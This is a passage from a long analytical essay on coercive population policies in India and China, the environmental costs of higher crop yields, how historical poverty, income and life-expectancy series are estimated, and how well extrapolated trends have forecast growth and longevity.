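Moss's charge that the predictions did harm rests mainly on what governments did to lower births. India had offered money for sterilization since the 1960s. In the state of Kerala, the payment in cash and food was worth about a month's income. In June 1975 Prime Minister Indira Gandhi suspended civil liberties, and her son Sanjay campaigned for sterilization. State governments set quotas. Officials withheld pay from teachers who failed to bring in enough people for sterilization, refused licences and rations to men who had not had the operation,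 and in some places sent the police to round men up. Surgeons sterilized about 8.3 million people in the year to March 1977, three times as many as the year before. An official inquiry recorded 1,774 deaths linked to the operations. Gandhi lost the election of March 1977, and sterilizations fell below 1 million in the following year.

In *The Population Bomb*, Ehrlich supported a proposal to sterilize every Indian man with three or more children, calling it "coercion in a good cause" and regretting that the United States had not offered helicopters, vehicles and surgical instruments. But there is little sign that Indian officials acted on his book, which appeared sixteen years after their family planning programme began. Foreign governments and lenders shared the belief behind the book and had more influence. In the mid-1960s President Lyndon Johnson used wheat shipments to press India on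 farming and family planning, and Robert McNamara, president of the World Bank, praised the Indian government's determination when he visited in November 1976. The forecasts made the sterilization drive look necessary to people who might otherwise have objected.

In China the link to a particular projection is closer. The government had promoted later marriage, longer gaps between births and fewer children since the early 1970s, and fertility had fallen from nearly six children per woman in 1970 to less than three by 1979. That year it began limiting most couples to one child. The anthropologist Susan Greenhalgh traced the scientific case for the limit to Song Jian, a missile engineer who had learned about population models related to *The Limits to Growth* during a 1978 trip to Europe. His team calculated that China would have more than 4 billion people by 2080 if women went on having three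 children each, but fertility was already below three and falling. Other scholars think party leaders had decided on the policy before they saw the figures and used them to justify it.

Local officials enforced the limit with heavy fines and, in many places, forced abortions and sterilizations. In 1983, the harshest year, doctors carried out about 21 million sterilizations and 14 million abortions, though nobody knows how many were forced. Many parents wanted a son and now had only one chance, so some aborted female fetuses. By the mid-2000s, about 120 boys were born for every 100 girls, compared with about 105 normally. The government did not allow all couples to have two children until 2016.

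The coercion seems to have added little to what persuasion had already achieved. De Silva and Tenreyro cite a review by the economist Junsen Zhang, who concluded that the one-child policy explains only a small part of China's fertility decline, because the earlier programme had already caused most of it. Thailand's fertility fell from more than six children per woman to two within about thirty years without comparable coercion. The clearest evidence against Ehrlich's claim that nobody would lose by acting on his book is that officials sterilized millions of people against their will.

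### What the larger harvests cost

Gollin and colleagues found that countries with larger gains from the new seeds used less land for crops than they otherwise would have, and Evenson and Gollin's model gave the same result for both rich and poor countries. Higher yields slowed the loss of wild habitat but didn't end it. Farming still takes up nearly half of the world's habitable land, and clearing forest for crops and cattle is the main reason wild species are losing their habitat.

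Less than half of the nitrogen that farmers put on their fields ends up in the harvest. Much of the rest washes into rivers and seas, where it feeds algae. Rotting algae use up the oxygen in the water, which has created large dead zones in the Baltic Sea and the Gulf of Mexico. Some of the nitrogen escapes as nitrous oxide, which warms the climate about 270 times as much as the same weight of carbon dioxide over a century. Factories also burn a great deal of natural gas to make the fertilizer.

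Food production as a whole causes between a quarter and a third of human greenhouse gas emissions, and the resulting warming makes farming harder. Ariel Ortiz-Bobea and colleagues estimated in 2021 that farm productivity was about 21 percent lower than it would have been without the climate change since 1961. Yields still rose because improvements in farming outweighed this loss, but the estimate implies that part of each year's research now goes to offsetting the damage.

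Mantell (2003) reported that when the Science article on Evenson and Gollin's study appeared that year, they told environmental critics it was unclear how else poor countries could have fed so many more people with less damage. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks farmers should have kept the old seeds. It is a less convincing defense of how governments managed the new ones, because they often subsidized fertilizer and pumping so heavily that farmers had no reason to save fertilizer or water.

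Groundwater is the clearest example. The new wheat and rice needed reliable water, so farmers in north-western India sank millions of wells, many of them running on free or very cheap electricity. Satellites that measure small changes in the earth's gravity showed that the region lost about 109 cubic kilometres of groundwater between 2002 and 2008. In Punjab, where India's Green Revolution began, farmers and towns now pump out about one and a half times as much groundwater each year as rain and rivers put back. Part of the state's harvest therefore depends on a shrinking stock of water, which can't be seen from the rising yields.

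## What the long record of living standards measures

Most claims about two centuries of progress rest on a handful of worldwide data series. Since 1950 all of them have improved by far more than any plausible error, but the figures for earlier years are much less certain. A rising world average can also hide losses, just as Punjab's crop yields hide its falling groundwater.

| Series | Early value | Around 1950 | Recent value |
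|---|---|---|---|
| Income per person, 2011 prices | roughly $1,200 (1820) | roughly $3,400 | roughly $16,700 (2022) |
| Extreme poverty, cost of basic needs | 76% (1820) | just over 50% | 10% (2018) |
| Extreme poverty, World Bank line | none | 60% | 10% (2025) |
| Life expectancy at birth | about 29 years (1800) | 46 years | 73 years (2024) |
| Children who die before age five | about 43% (1800) | about 22% | under 4% (2023) |
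| Height of adult men | about 162 cm (born 1896) | none | about 171 cm (born 1996) |
| Undernourished people | none | about a third of people in developing countries (1970) | about 8% of the world (2024) |

### How researchers build the series

The income figures come from the Maddison Project at the University of Groningen, which continues Angus Maddison's work. Its researchers start from a recent year for which statisticians compared prices across countries, and express each country's income in international dollars, which buy as much in any country as a dollar does in the United States. They work backwards from there, using historians' estimates of how fast each economy grew. The Groningen Growth and Development Centre's *Maddison Project Database 2023* (2023) covers 169 countries. For 13 of them, according to the centre's announcement *The Maddison Project* (2024), its estimates go back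 centuries before the Industrial Revolution.

Small errors add up over such long periods. If statisticians overstate inflation by 0.2 percentage points a year, they understate growth by the same amount, and working back 200 years makes their figure for the first year about 50 percent too high. The choice of starting year also matters, which is why Bolt and van Zanden (2025), in *Maddison‐style estimates of the evolution of the world economy*, compare the biases of three ways of choosing it. Our World in Data warns that even British price data are doubtful for 1908 to 1950, because two world wars caused large price swings.

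Many modern goods did not exist in 1820 at any price. The banker Nathan Rothschild, perhaps the richest man of his time, died in 1836 of an infection that antibiotics would probably have cured. William Nordhaus calculated that buying the light a bulb gives in about an hour took more than five hours of work in 1800 and less than a second of work in 1992. Ordinary price indexes recorded only a small part of the fall in the price of light, so the income series probably understates progress.

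Undercounting unpaid work and common resources biases the series toward overstating growth. Families used to grow vegetables, gather firewood on common land and make their own clothes, and national accounts include little of this. When people start buying these things, measured income rises by the full price, even if they consume no more than before.

Life expectancy and child mortality do not depend on prices, so they are the best evidence that the long improvement is real. Life expectancy at birth is the average age people would reach if today's death rates at each age never changed. Deaths in childhood lower it sharply. If a third of babies die at birth and everyone else lives to 60, life expectancy is 40, so a figure of 29 does not mean that adults died at 29. Our World in Data's *Extreme poverty* reports that before modern times one in two children everywhere died before adulthood, which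 is consistent with 43 percent dying before the age of five.

Few countries recorded deaths in 1800. Sweden has national figures from 1751 onward, but the world figure for 1800 is a historian's estimate from scattered local records. Even for 1950, demographers rely partly on later surveys that asked mothers how many of their children had died.

Adult height reflects food and illness in childhood, and army records and skeletons provide evidence of it for times when nobody recorded incomes. But army recruits are not a cross-section of the population. When jobs are plentiful, armies may attract poorer and shorter men, so recruits can get shorter even if the population does not.

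The hunger series is an estimate, not a count of hungry people. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization estimates the calories available in each country, makes an assumption about how unequally people share them, and calculates how many people fall below a minimum. Allen (2013), in *Poverty Lines in History, Theory, and Current International Practice*, gives that minimum as between 1,750 and 1,950 calories a day, depending mainly on the ages of the population.

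### How poor was the world in 1820?

The best-known graph of long-run poverty, by the economist Martin Ravallion, appears to show that about 90 percent of people were extremely poor in the early nineteenth century. The psychologist Steven Pinker made the graph famous in *Enlightenment Now* (2018). Its early figures come from François Bourguignon and Christian Morrisson, who estimated the 1820 rate at 84 percent, and its later figures come from household surveys.

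For the early years, researchers estimate poverty by taking a country's average income from its national accounts, assuming a level of inequality, and calculating the share of people below a fixed line, long set at $1.90 a day. If the average is $3 a day and incomes are about as unequal as in Brazil today, half the people are below the line under the usual assumption about the shape of the distribution. If the accounts miss a quarter of what people consumed, the true average is $4, and 38 percent are poor.

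Sullivan and Hickel (2023), in *Capitalism and extreme poverty*, argue that income accounts miss a great deal, especially where colonial governments took over common land and replaced food crops with export crops. Measured income per person in India rose by 27 percent between 1870 and 1921, while life expectancy fell from 26.7 years in the 1880s to 21.9 in the 1910s. The figure for the 1910s includes the 1918 influenza pandemic, which killed more than 12 million Indians, so it is weak evidence about the economy. But life expectancy had already dropped to 22.8 in the 1890s, a decade of severe famines, and the income series does not reflect that decline.

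They also object that the fixed line follows prices in general, whereas poor people spend most of their money on food. The alternative is to work out the cost of basic needs in each country and year. Allen's *Absolute Poverty* uses linear programming to find the cheapest combination of foods that supplies enough nutrients, then adds the cost of housing, clothing and fuel.

Suppose a person needs 2,100 calories and 50 grams of protein a day. A kilo of rice costs $1 and has 3,600 calories and 70 grams of protein, and a kilo of lentils costs $2 and has 3,500 calories and 250 grams of protein. Rice alone would cost 71 cents a day, because it takes extra rice to get enough protein. The cheapest diet is about 530 grams of rice and 50 grams of lentils, for 64 cents. If the price of rice doubles, that diet costs $1.17, although a general price index might hardly move.

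In *Global extreme poverty*, Moatsos priced basic needs in almost every country since 1820 and found that 76 percent of people were extremely poor in 1820, compared with 79 percent using the $1.90-a-day line. Changing the line therefore made little difference to the world figure, but Allen, who also prices basic needs, gets far lower rates for particular countries.

| Country | Moatsos | Allen |
|---|---|---|
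| Britain | 80% in 1820 | under 10% by 1688 |
| India | 65% in 1820 | about 25% in the north, early 1800s |
| United States | 26% in 1850 | almost none, mid-1800s |

Allen's figures for England and India are in *Poverty and the Labor Market* (2020), and Sullivan and Hickel report the American figure. Moatsos's poverty line for Britain is high, at just under $5 a day for most of the nineteenth century. He also infers the incomes of the poor from national income, whereas Allen uses surveys of what people consumed and old tables listing the incomes of each social class. Allen's sources show more directly how poor people lived, but they exist for few places, and his Indian figure comes from one region, Bihar.

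If Allen is right about these three countries, the world's extreme poverty rate in 1820 falls from 76 percent to about 65. China matters more, since it accounts for 288 million of the 757 million poor people in Moatsos's total. Allen calculates that the poverty rate averages 36 percent in countries where a labourer's full-time wage cannot support a family at subsistence. If China's rate in 1820 was 36 percent rather than 76, the world rate falls further, to about half.

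The historical data cannot resolve this question. Moatsos gives the data for 1820 and 1870 his lowest quality grade in every region. His price data begin in 1924, when they covered 14 percent of the world's population. His extrapolated prices for years before 1884 cover only 23 percent.

Sullivan and Hickel go further, arguing that the spread of capitalism from the sixteenth century made people poorer until labour movements and independence movements improved their lives. Their evidence is wages, heights and deaths in five regions. In Ghana, for example, wages fell by 81 percent between the 1720s and the 1860s, during and after the height of the slave trade. They acknowledge that their wage series are based on an assumed 250 days of work a year, use somewhat different baskets of goods, and come from large employers such as monasteries and trading companies.

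A reply, *Re-examining extreme poverty before and after the transition to capitalism, 1300s–1900s* (2024), agrees that nobody has good evidence for an extreme poverty rate of 90 percent, and adds that the data are too sparse to estimate any world rate before 1800. It disputes the claim about capitalism. It identifies capitalism by sustained growth in output per person, which England had from the seventeenth century and most of Europe did not. Labourers' wages held up in London but fell close to subsistence in cities elsewhere. Sullivan and Hickel measure the decline from the high wages of the fifteenth century, which the reply attributes to the labour shortage after the Black Death. The reply's argument is more convincing for Europe than for the colonies, where conquest and forced labour did obvious harm whether or not one calls them capitalism.

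For recent decades, the dispute is mostly about China. By the $1.90 line, Chinese poverty fell from 66 percent in 1990 to 19 percent in 2005. If one accepts the government's official food prices, poverty rose from almost zero in 1990 to 68 percent in 1995, then fell to 24 percent by 2005. Moatsos doubted that shops had food to sell at those prices, so he averaged the result with one from a different method. Sullivan and Hickel think the state did supply food at those prices.

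The choice of method also affects the global record. In ZNetwork's *New data on global poverty*, Hickel calculates that the share of people unable to afford basic needs fell by less than 6 percentage points between 1980 and 2011, to 17 percent, while their number rose from 1.01 billion to 1.20 billion. But Chinese life expectancy kept rising through the 1990s, which would be surprising if two-thirds of the country had fallen into extreme poverty. By 2018 the methods agree again, with a global share of about 10 percent.

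### Gains that came late and sometimes reversed

The worldwide average makes progress look smoother than it was anywhere. Moatsos's regional figures show the percentage of people in extreme poverty:

| Region | 1820 | 1900 | 1950 | 1990 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Western Europe | 73 | 41 | 21 | 0 | 1 |
| Eastern Europe and former Soviet Union | 91 | 43 | 19 | 1 | 2 |
| Latin America and Caribbean | 85 | 74 | 45 | 17 | 7 |
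| East Asia | 78 | 76 | 82 | 37 | 5 |
| South and Southeast Asia | 69 | 66 | 67 | 47 | 10 |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 91 | 91 | 70 | 58 | 37 |

In Asia, the extreme poverty rate barely fell for a century and a quarter, then fell by more than four-fifths in about seventy years. Because populations grew, about 760 million people worldwide were extremely poor in 2018, as many as in 1820. The number had been 2 billion in 1995.

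Industrialization did not improve every measure at first. English wages grew slowly and English heights fell. American men born around 1890 were about 3 to 4 centimetres shorter than those born around 1830, although income per person had more than doubled. Historians blame crowded cities, disease and more expensive food, and some suspect that part of the apparent decline comes from changes in who joined the army.

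The First World War and the upheavals that followed raised extreme poverty in Eastern Europe from 38 percent in 1913 to 64 percent in 1921. In Western Europe, the Second World War raised it by about 10 percentage points, to 35 percent. Both regions recovered within a generation. After the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, poverty in the region rose from 1 percent to between 10 and 15 percent, and stayed there until 2000.

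In sub-Saharan Africa, average income was lower in the mid-1990s than in 1980. Prices for its exports had fallen, governments were deep in debt, and several countries were at war. Sullivan and Hickel put much of the blame on the spending cuts and market reforms that the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund required in return for loans. AIDS then cut life expectancy in Zimbabwe from about 60 years in the late 1980s to about 45 in the early 2000s. Africans born in the 1980s were, on average, only half a centimetre taller as adults than those born in 1860.

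The Covid-19 pandemic lowered world life expectancy by almost two years between 2019 and 2021. The World Bank estimated at the time that it also pushed about 70 million people into extreme poverty in 2020. Life expectancy had recovered by 2023, but the share of people undernourished was still higher in 2024 than before the pandemic.

### Why extreme poverty may stop falling

The World Bank counts people as extremely poor if they live on less than $3 a day in 2021 prices. It derives this line from the national poverty lines of poor countries. In June 2025 it raised the line from $2.15, mostly because those countries had revised their own lines. Our World in Data explains that the change added 125 million people to the count without making anyone poorer. According to the World Bank (2026), 2.3 billion people were extremely poor by the new line in 1990, and 824 million, or 10.1 percent of humanity,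 were in 2024.

The economist Max Roser's *The end of progress against extreme poverty?* (Our World in Data, 2025) presents World Bank projections in which the number of people in extreme poverty falls only from 831 million in 2025 to 793 million in 2030, then rises. That would be a sharp change from the previous 35 years, when about 115,000 people a day left extreme poverty, but it could happen without any country doing worse than before.

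Suppose the world has two groups of poor people. The first, 1,600 million people in fast-growing economies, shrinks by 60 percent every decade. The second, 300 million people in stagnant economies, grows by 25 percent every decade, in line with the population.

| Decade | Poor in growing economies (millions) | Poor in stagnant economies (millions) | Total (millions) | Change in the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
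| 0 | 1,600 | 300 | 1,900 | |
| 1 | 640 | 375 | 1,015 | −47% |
| 2 | 256 | 469 | 725 | −29% |
| 3 | 102 | 586 | 688 | −5% |
| 4 | 41 | 732 | 773 | +12% |

Each group's trend stays constant, but the total falls for thirty years and then rises. The change in the total is an average of the two trends, weighted by each group's share of the poor. At the start, 84 percent of the poor live in growing economies, so the average is close to −60 percent. By the third decade, 85 percent live in stagnant ones, and the average approaches +25 percent. Extrapolating the total after the first or second decade would have produced a badly wrong forecast, while extrapolating each group separately would have predicted the rise.

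Without China and India, the fall in extreme poverty since 1990 is much smaller. The World Bank's *Five facts about extreme poverty in the world in long time horizon* recounts that China had about a billion extremely poor people in 1990 and almost none by 2015, and that India's numbers began to fall steeply about a decade after China's. Most of today's extremely poor people live in sub-Saharan Africa, many of them in economies that have not grown for decades. Income per person in Madagascar is about what it was in 1950. The country's average income is below the extreme poverty line, so sharing income equally would not end extreme poverty there.

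The World Bank's *The extreme poor are being left behind in a growing world* reports that world consumption has risen by 70 percent since 1990 with little improvement for the extremely poor. This is partly a result of how the group is defined, because anyone who passes $3 a day leaves it, so the average within it can never rise far. The better evidence of stagnation is that the same countries remain poor. Mahler, in *Extreme poverty*, counts 43 countries where progress has stalled or reversed, and warns that on their current path 600 million more people could be extremely poor by 2050.

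To make these projections, the World Bank's researchers take each country's latest survey of household incomes or spending and adjust everyone's income by the economy's forecast growth, assuming inequality stays the same. For the years after 2030, they use each country's average growth from 2015 to 2024, a decade that includes the pandemic. The method still extrapolates, but for each country separately instead of for the world as a whole. In 1980 it would have projected stagnation for Bangladesh, where people were hardly richer than in 1950, but average income there has roughly quadrupled since. Roser stresses that the figures are projections, not predictions.

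The projected turn is also small compared with the uncertainty in the data. In September 2026 the World Bank lowered its estimate of the number of extremely poor people in 2024 by 22.5 million, mainly because of a new survey in South Asia. That is more than half of the projected fall of 38 million between 2025 and 2030. Nigeria, which had more extremely poor people than any other African country in Moatsos's figures for 2018, has not held a census since 2006, so nobody knows its population precisely. The exact year of the turn therefore means little, but the slowdown is already visible. Roser pointed to it in 2018 and 2019, before the pandemic made it worse.

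The UN's multidimensional poverty index, which counts people who lack several basics at once, such as schooling, clean water and enough food, shows a similar pattern. allAfrica's *Rise in Poverty Is 'A Wake-Up Call for the World'* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the index rose for the first time since its creation in 2010, to 1.2 billion people, 51.5 million more than in the previous edition. Population growth contributed to the rise, while 33 countries reduced their poverty rates, according to The Straits Times' *Global poverty index rises for first time since its 2010 creation* (2026). The index uses surveys from different years, so the increase may not have happened within one year.

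Most people may still become richer even if extreme poverty stops falling. Roser expects the number of people living on less than $5 or $10 a day to keep declining. Average income could then rise every year while the poorest countries gain nothing, and a forecast that living standards will keep improving would be wrong for hundreds of millions of people even though it was right on average.

### What the series leave out

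All of these series describe past and present people, so they miss the delayed damage from today's carbon dioxide. Income per person is especially misleading here because national accounts add the value of the coal a country burns and the cost of rebuilding after a flood, but subtract nothing for a warmer climate or an emptied aquifer. A country can raise its measured income for decades by using up resources its children will need.

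The series also don't record the loss of other species. By 2025 the International Union for Conservation of Nature had assessed about 170,000 species and listed more than 48,000 as threatened with extinction. Some of these losses will eventually harm people, for example through poorer fisheries or fewer pollinating insects, and would then show up in income or hunger. Most will never harm people, and whether those matter depends on whether one values wild species for their own sake.

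If the suffering of farm animals matters morally, their treatment is the largest omission from the record of living standards. People now slaughter more than 80 billion land animals a year, about ten times as many as in 1961. Most are chickens, many of which live in crowded sheds and are bred to grow so fast that their legs often fail. Cheap chicken appears only as a gain in data on income and nutrition. Someone who gives even a small weight to each bird could conclude that total welfare has fallen while human living standards have risen.

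## Tests of projecting past growth forward

People who expect living standards to keep rising often argue from how long they have already risen. Researchers can test this argument out of sample by extending a trend using only data up to some past year, then comparing the forecast with what happened next. The results have depended heavily on which trend the forecaster chose.

### Keynes's forecast for 2030

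At the start of the Great Depression, the British economist John Maynard Keynes forecast in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930) that living standards in "progressive countries" would be four to eight times as high in a hundred years, which implies growth of 1.4 to 2.1 percent a year. He thought living standards in Europe and the United States had risen about fourfold since around 1700. He expected the next century to match or double that gain because he thought capital could grow by 2 percent a year and technical efficiency was improving by more than 1 percent a year.

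Crafts (2021), in *The 15-Hour Week*, compared Keynes's forecast with what happened in Britain. By 2011 real GDP per person was 5.15 times its 1931 level, already inside Keynes's range with 19 years to go, although Britain had grown more slowly than most other rich countries. Consumption per person had risen 4.7 times. Crafts used five-year averages, which reduces the distortion from starting in a slump. Keynes thought the struggle for subsistence could be nearly over within a century if there were no important wars and no important increase in population. The Second World War began nine years after his forecast and the world's population has since quadrupled, yet incomes still rose as he predicted.

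Keynes was much less successful in forecasting working hours. He expected people to work about fifteen hours a week, or 780 hours a year. British men worked about 2,500 hours a year in 1931 and 1,840 in 2011, and most of the fall came before 1981. This forecast also followed a long trend, since working hours had been falling for a century when he wrote. Economists have suggested that the decline slowed because higher wages make an hour off more expensive, new products create new wants, and people spend to keep up with their neighbours.

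Crafts adds that people now need to save for a much longer old age. A 20-year-old British man could expect 4.7 years of retirement in 1931 and 16.4 in 2011. His expected lifetime hours outside paid work rose by 58 percent, slightly more than the 53 percent Crafts thinks Keynes would have forecast. Some of the extra time went into housework, as more wives took jobs, and leisure alone rose by 42 percent. This partly supports the idea behind Keynes's forecast, but it relies on Crafts's guesses about what Keynes would have assumed, and his prediction of a fifteen-hour week was still far too low.

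In 1935 the demographer Enid Charles projected that British life expectancy would reach its maximum of about 68 years in 1965. By 2011 it was 79 for men.

### The straight line in life expectancy

Charles was one of many experts who set a limit that proved too low. In 1928 the American statistician Louis Dublin calculated that life expectancy could not rise above 64.75 years, unaware that non-Maori women in New Zealand had passed that figure in 1921. In 1990 S. Jay Olshansky and colleagues wrote that life expectancy at age 50 should not exceed 35 more years unless researchers learned to slow ageing. Japanese women passed that limit in 1996. Oeppen and Vaupel (2002), in *Broken limits to life expectancy*, found that people had passed such limits an average of five years after publication.

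Oeppen and Vaupel also found a regular trend in the highest female life expectancy in any country each year. It rose from about 45 in Sweden in 1840 to almost 85 in Japan, an increase of 0.243 years, or nearly three months, per year. A straight line accounted for 99 percent of the variation. They called it reasonable to extend the line, which would bring the record to 100 in about six decades. Vaupel said in the Los Angeles Times article *We Can Live Far Longer, Study Says* that the increase had been so linear that it was "likely to continue".

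Japanese women had a life expectancy of 84.6 years in 2000, and the trend line implied a gain of 4.6 years by 2019. They gained a little under 3. Counting Hong Kong, which is not a country, raises the gain in the record to about 3.5 years, because women there had a life expectancy of about 88 by then. The pandemic came later, so it cannot explain the shortfall. The record kept rising, though more slowly than before, so the forecast was still better than Dublin's or Olshansky's.

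The likely reason is that the straight line combined several different improvements. *Will life expectancy increase indefinitely by three months every year?*, a reply to Oeppen and Vaupel published by the French demographic institute INED, argues that the pace of gains had varied all along. Life expectancy rose faster while doctors and sanitation defeated infectious diseases than during the later fight against heart disease.

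Saving children adds more years than saving old people, but rich countries have few child deaths left to prevent. If ten in every hundred babies die and the rest live to 80 on average, saving them all would raise life expectancy by eight years. If only three in a thousand die, saving them all would add about three months, or one year's progress on the old trend.

Andrade, Camarda and Pifarré i Arolas (2025), in *Cohort mortality forecasts indicate signs of deceleration in life expectancy gains*, measured the slowdown in cohort life expectancy, which, unlike the ordinary measure, is the average age that people born in a given year actually reach. In the leading country, it rose by 0.46 years for each successive birth year from 1900 to 1938. At that rate, women born in 1980 would live to 100 on average.

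Many people born after 1938 are still alive, so Andrade and colleagues used six methods to forecast their remaining years in 23 rich countries. For people born between 1939 and 2000, the methods gave life expectancy gains of 0.22 to 0.29 years per cohort, 37 to 52 percent slower than before. No cohort was forecast to reach a life expectancy of 100. In Switzerland, often the leading country, smaller gains among children under five caused more than half of the slowdown. Those deaths are already on record, so this part of the slowdown does not depend on any forecast. Doubling the forecast pace of improvement at every age still left Swiss gains well below their earlier rate.

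The team also tried five of the methods on people born between 1919 and 1938, whose lifetimes are known. The most accurate method was off by 0.36 years on average and the least accurate by 2.37, and several methods tended to guess too low. For the next twenty cohorts, the forecasts from these two methods fall 2.75 and 3.01 years short of the old trend. Pessimistic bias could therefore explain about an eighth of the first method's shortfall and four-fifths of the second's. The slowdown looks real, but its size is uncertain. The claim that lifespans are rising more slowly is also much weaker than the claim that they have a ceiling, and there is still no good evidence of where a ceiling might be.

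### One decade's growth and the next

Economic growth in a single country is much harder to extrapolate than life expectancy. Easterly, Kremer and colleagues (1993), in *Good Policy or Good Luck?*, found a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.3 between a country's growth in one decade and its growth in the next. A correlation of 1 would allow exact predictions, and a correlation of 0 would make past growth useless as a predictor. Pritchett and Summers (2014), in *Asiaphoria Meets Regression to the Mean*, repeated the test with newer data covering up to 142 countries.

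| Decades compared | Correlation of growth rates | Share of variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| Next to each other | 0.24 to 0.36 | 6 to 13% |
| One decade between them | 0.08 to 0.28 | 1 to 8% |
| Two decades between them | −0.02 to 0.15 | 0 to 2% |

The instability of growth rates is surprising because the things economists usually credit for growth, such as schooling and sound government, change slowly. Easterly and colleagues found correlations of 0.6 to 0.9 between decades for those characteristics. Income levels are stable too, with a correlation of 0.92 between 1960 and 1988. One explanation is that a country's institutions and education determine how rich it is relative to others, while world technology determines how fast all countries grow. In that case, luck produces most of the differences in growth over a decade. Easterly and colleagues found that changes in the prices of a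 country's exports and imports had large effects, and estimated that war cost Uganda about 3 percentage points of growth a year in the 1970s.

Exceptional growth usually moves back towards the average because the luck behind it seldom lasts. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. In the simplest equation Pritchett and Summers estimated, a country's yearly growth in the 2000s equals 2.3 percent plus about a fifth of its growth in the 1990s, so a country that had grown by 9 percent a year would be expected to slow to 4.1 percent. Forecasters have often ignored this tendency. Pritchett and Summers recall that in 1961 Paul Samuelson, in his economics textbook, gave the Soviet economy a substantial chance of overtaking the American one by the 1980s, and that in the late 1980s many people expected Japan to keep outcompeting everyone.

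They used China as an example. They calculated that if its growth had continued at the 2013 pace, its economy would have grown from $8.9 trillion to $60 trillion in twenty years, or about 2.6-fold in the first ten. Their forecast based on regression to the mean, 4.1 percent a year, implied 1.5-fold growth over the same ten years. By official figures, which some economists think are too high, the economy grew about 1.8-fold between 2013 and 2023, closer to the second forecast. One country is weak evidence, and China grew faster than regression to the mean implied, but extending the trend would have overestimated its growth by much more.

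These results also bear on the World Bank's projections of extreme poverty, which extend each country's recent growth. Some of the stagnant economies will probably do better than projected, because a bad decade is seldom followed by one just as bad. But even average growth would not guarantee that a country as poor as Madagascar catches up with the rest of the world, because relative income levels change slowly.

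### How wide the range is after a century

Good and bad decades in different countries partly cancel out, so world income per person is steadier than any one country's. But small differences in the growth rate lead to very large differences in income over a century. The last column starts from average world income in 2022.

| Growth per year | Income after 100 years, as a multiple | Income per person, starting from $16,700 |
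|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.7 | about $45,000 |
| 2% | 7.2 | about $121,000 |
| 3% | 19.2 | about $321,000 |

Müller, Stock and Watson (2019), in *An Econometric Model of International Long-run Growth Dynamics*, estimated how likely such rates are, using income data for 113 countries from 1900 to 2017. In their model, each country's income is the sum of a worldwide trend, which can speed up or slow down, and the country's distance from that trend, which often takes centuries to shrink by half.

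The model forecasts average world growth of 2.0 percent a year over the next hundred years, with a two-thirds chance that it falls between 1.1 and 3.0 percent. Growth in that range would make people between 3 and 19 times as rich as now. Keynes's range, in which the highest outcome was only twice the lowest, looks overconfident by comparison, even though he turned out to be right. The ranges for single countries are even wider. For Liberia, the model's 90 percent range includes the possibility that income in fifty years will still be below its 1960s level.

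Müller and colleagues tested the model by making forecasts using only the data up to 1977, 1987 or 1997. The forecast ranges from 1987 and 1997 were about right, but those from 1977 were too optimistic, with about half of the countries ending up in the bottom quarter of the predicted outcomes. When they projected each country from its own record alone, South Korea came out more than six times as rich as the United States in a hundred years.

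Part of the forecast range comes from Müller and colleagues' judgment. A century of data is too short to show how much the world's long-run growth rate drifts, so their estimate of the drift depends mostly on what they assumed in advance. When they allowed more drift, the central forecast fell and the range widened.

Peter Christensen, Kenneth Gillingham and William Nordhaus reached similar results in *Uncertainty in Forecasts of Long-Run Economic Growth* (2018) by surveying growth experts and using a statistical method related to Müller and colleagues'. Their central estimate for world growth per person from 2010 to 2100 is 2.1 percent a year, with a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points. Growth within one standard deviation of that estimate, 1.0 to 3.2 percent a year, would make people between 2.4 and 17 times as rich in 2100 as in 2010. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve, there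 is about a 3 percent chance that they will be no richer.

These are much better grounds for expecting growth than a single trend line fitted to the past, because they include the wars and depressions of the twentieth century. But no statistical model can estimate the chance of something that has not happened in its data, and world population has not yet had a long decline in modern times.

### Different curves through the same history

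Both studies treat growth as a percentage that varies around some average, which amounts to assuming that growth is exponential. But economists have fitted other curves to the same history, each based on a different explanation of how new ideas raise output.

In the standard exponential account, a new idea improves everything people already do by some percentage. A better engine, for example, raises output by the same 1 percent in a poor economy as in a rich one. A steady flow of ideas therefore adds more dollars to output each year.

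The economist Thomas Philippon argued in *Additive Growth* (2022) that ideas raise productivity by fixed amounts rather than by fixed percentages. If productivity stands at 100 and rises by 2 a year, it grows by 2 percent at first, but only by 1 percent once it reaches 200. He studied total factor productivity, the part of output that growth in labour and capital does not explain, and found that straight lines predicted it better than exponential curves in the United States and most of 22 other countries. On this view, people would keep getting richer, but at an ever lower percentage rate. However, his lines need occasional breaks at which the yearly steps become larger, including one around 1930 that he links to electricity. This is a weakness because a line with enough breaks can follow almost any curve, and nobody can predict the next break.

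Michael Kremer's theory that larger populations produce ideas faster implies hyperbolic growth. He tested it with a natural experiment. When the ice sheets melted about twelve thousand years ago, rising seas cut off the Americas, Australia and Tasmania from Eurasia and Africa. If population drives invention, the largest landmass should have advanced furthest. By 1500 it had the most advanced technology and the densest population, followed by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania in order of size. Population growth stopped fitting the theory in the 1960s, when richer people were having fewer children.

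David Roodman, then a researcher at the American grant-maker Open Philanthropy, applied a similar idea to total world output in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020). He fitted a hyperbolic curve with random shocks to estimates going back to 10,000 BC. The typical path reached infinity around 2047. Roodman did not think this would happen, but he took it as a reason not to rule out a great acceleration. World output has grown more slowly than his curve implied since the 1970s, and the doomsday equation of 1960 had failed in the same way. His curve's fit to the distant past is also less impressive than it looks, because the early output figures are largely population estimates multiplied by an assumed income near subsistence.

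Charles Jones, a Stanford economist, starts from the number of people looking for ideas. In his model,

*g* = *aR*/*A*^*β*

where *g* is the growth rate of technology, *R* is the number of researchers, *A* is the level of technology, and *a* is a constant. The exponent *β* measures how much harder ideas become to find as people use up the easy ones. When it is 0, steady growth needs only a constant number of researchers. Jones, Nicholas Bloom and two colleagues estimated in 2020 that *β* is about 3 for the American economy. Since the 1930s, American research effort had risen about 23-fold while growth stayed the same or slowed. The steady 2 percent trend therefore depended on an input that had to keep growing.

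If the population shrinks, the number of researchers eventually shrinks too, and growth fades. In *The End of Economic Growth?* (2022), Jones showed that living standards then approach a fixed level while the population falls towards zero, a result he called the "empty planet". If technology is now growing at rate *g* and the number of researchers falls at a constant rate *n*, technology approaches its present level multiplied by e^(*g*/*n*) when *β* is 0, meaning ideas stay equally easy to find, and by (1 + *βg*/*n*)^(1/*β*) otherwise. With 2 percent growth and a 1 percent decline, technology would eventually rise 7.4-fold if *β* is 0, but only 1.9-fold if *β* is 3.

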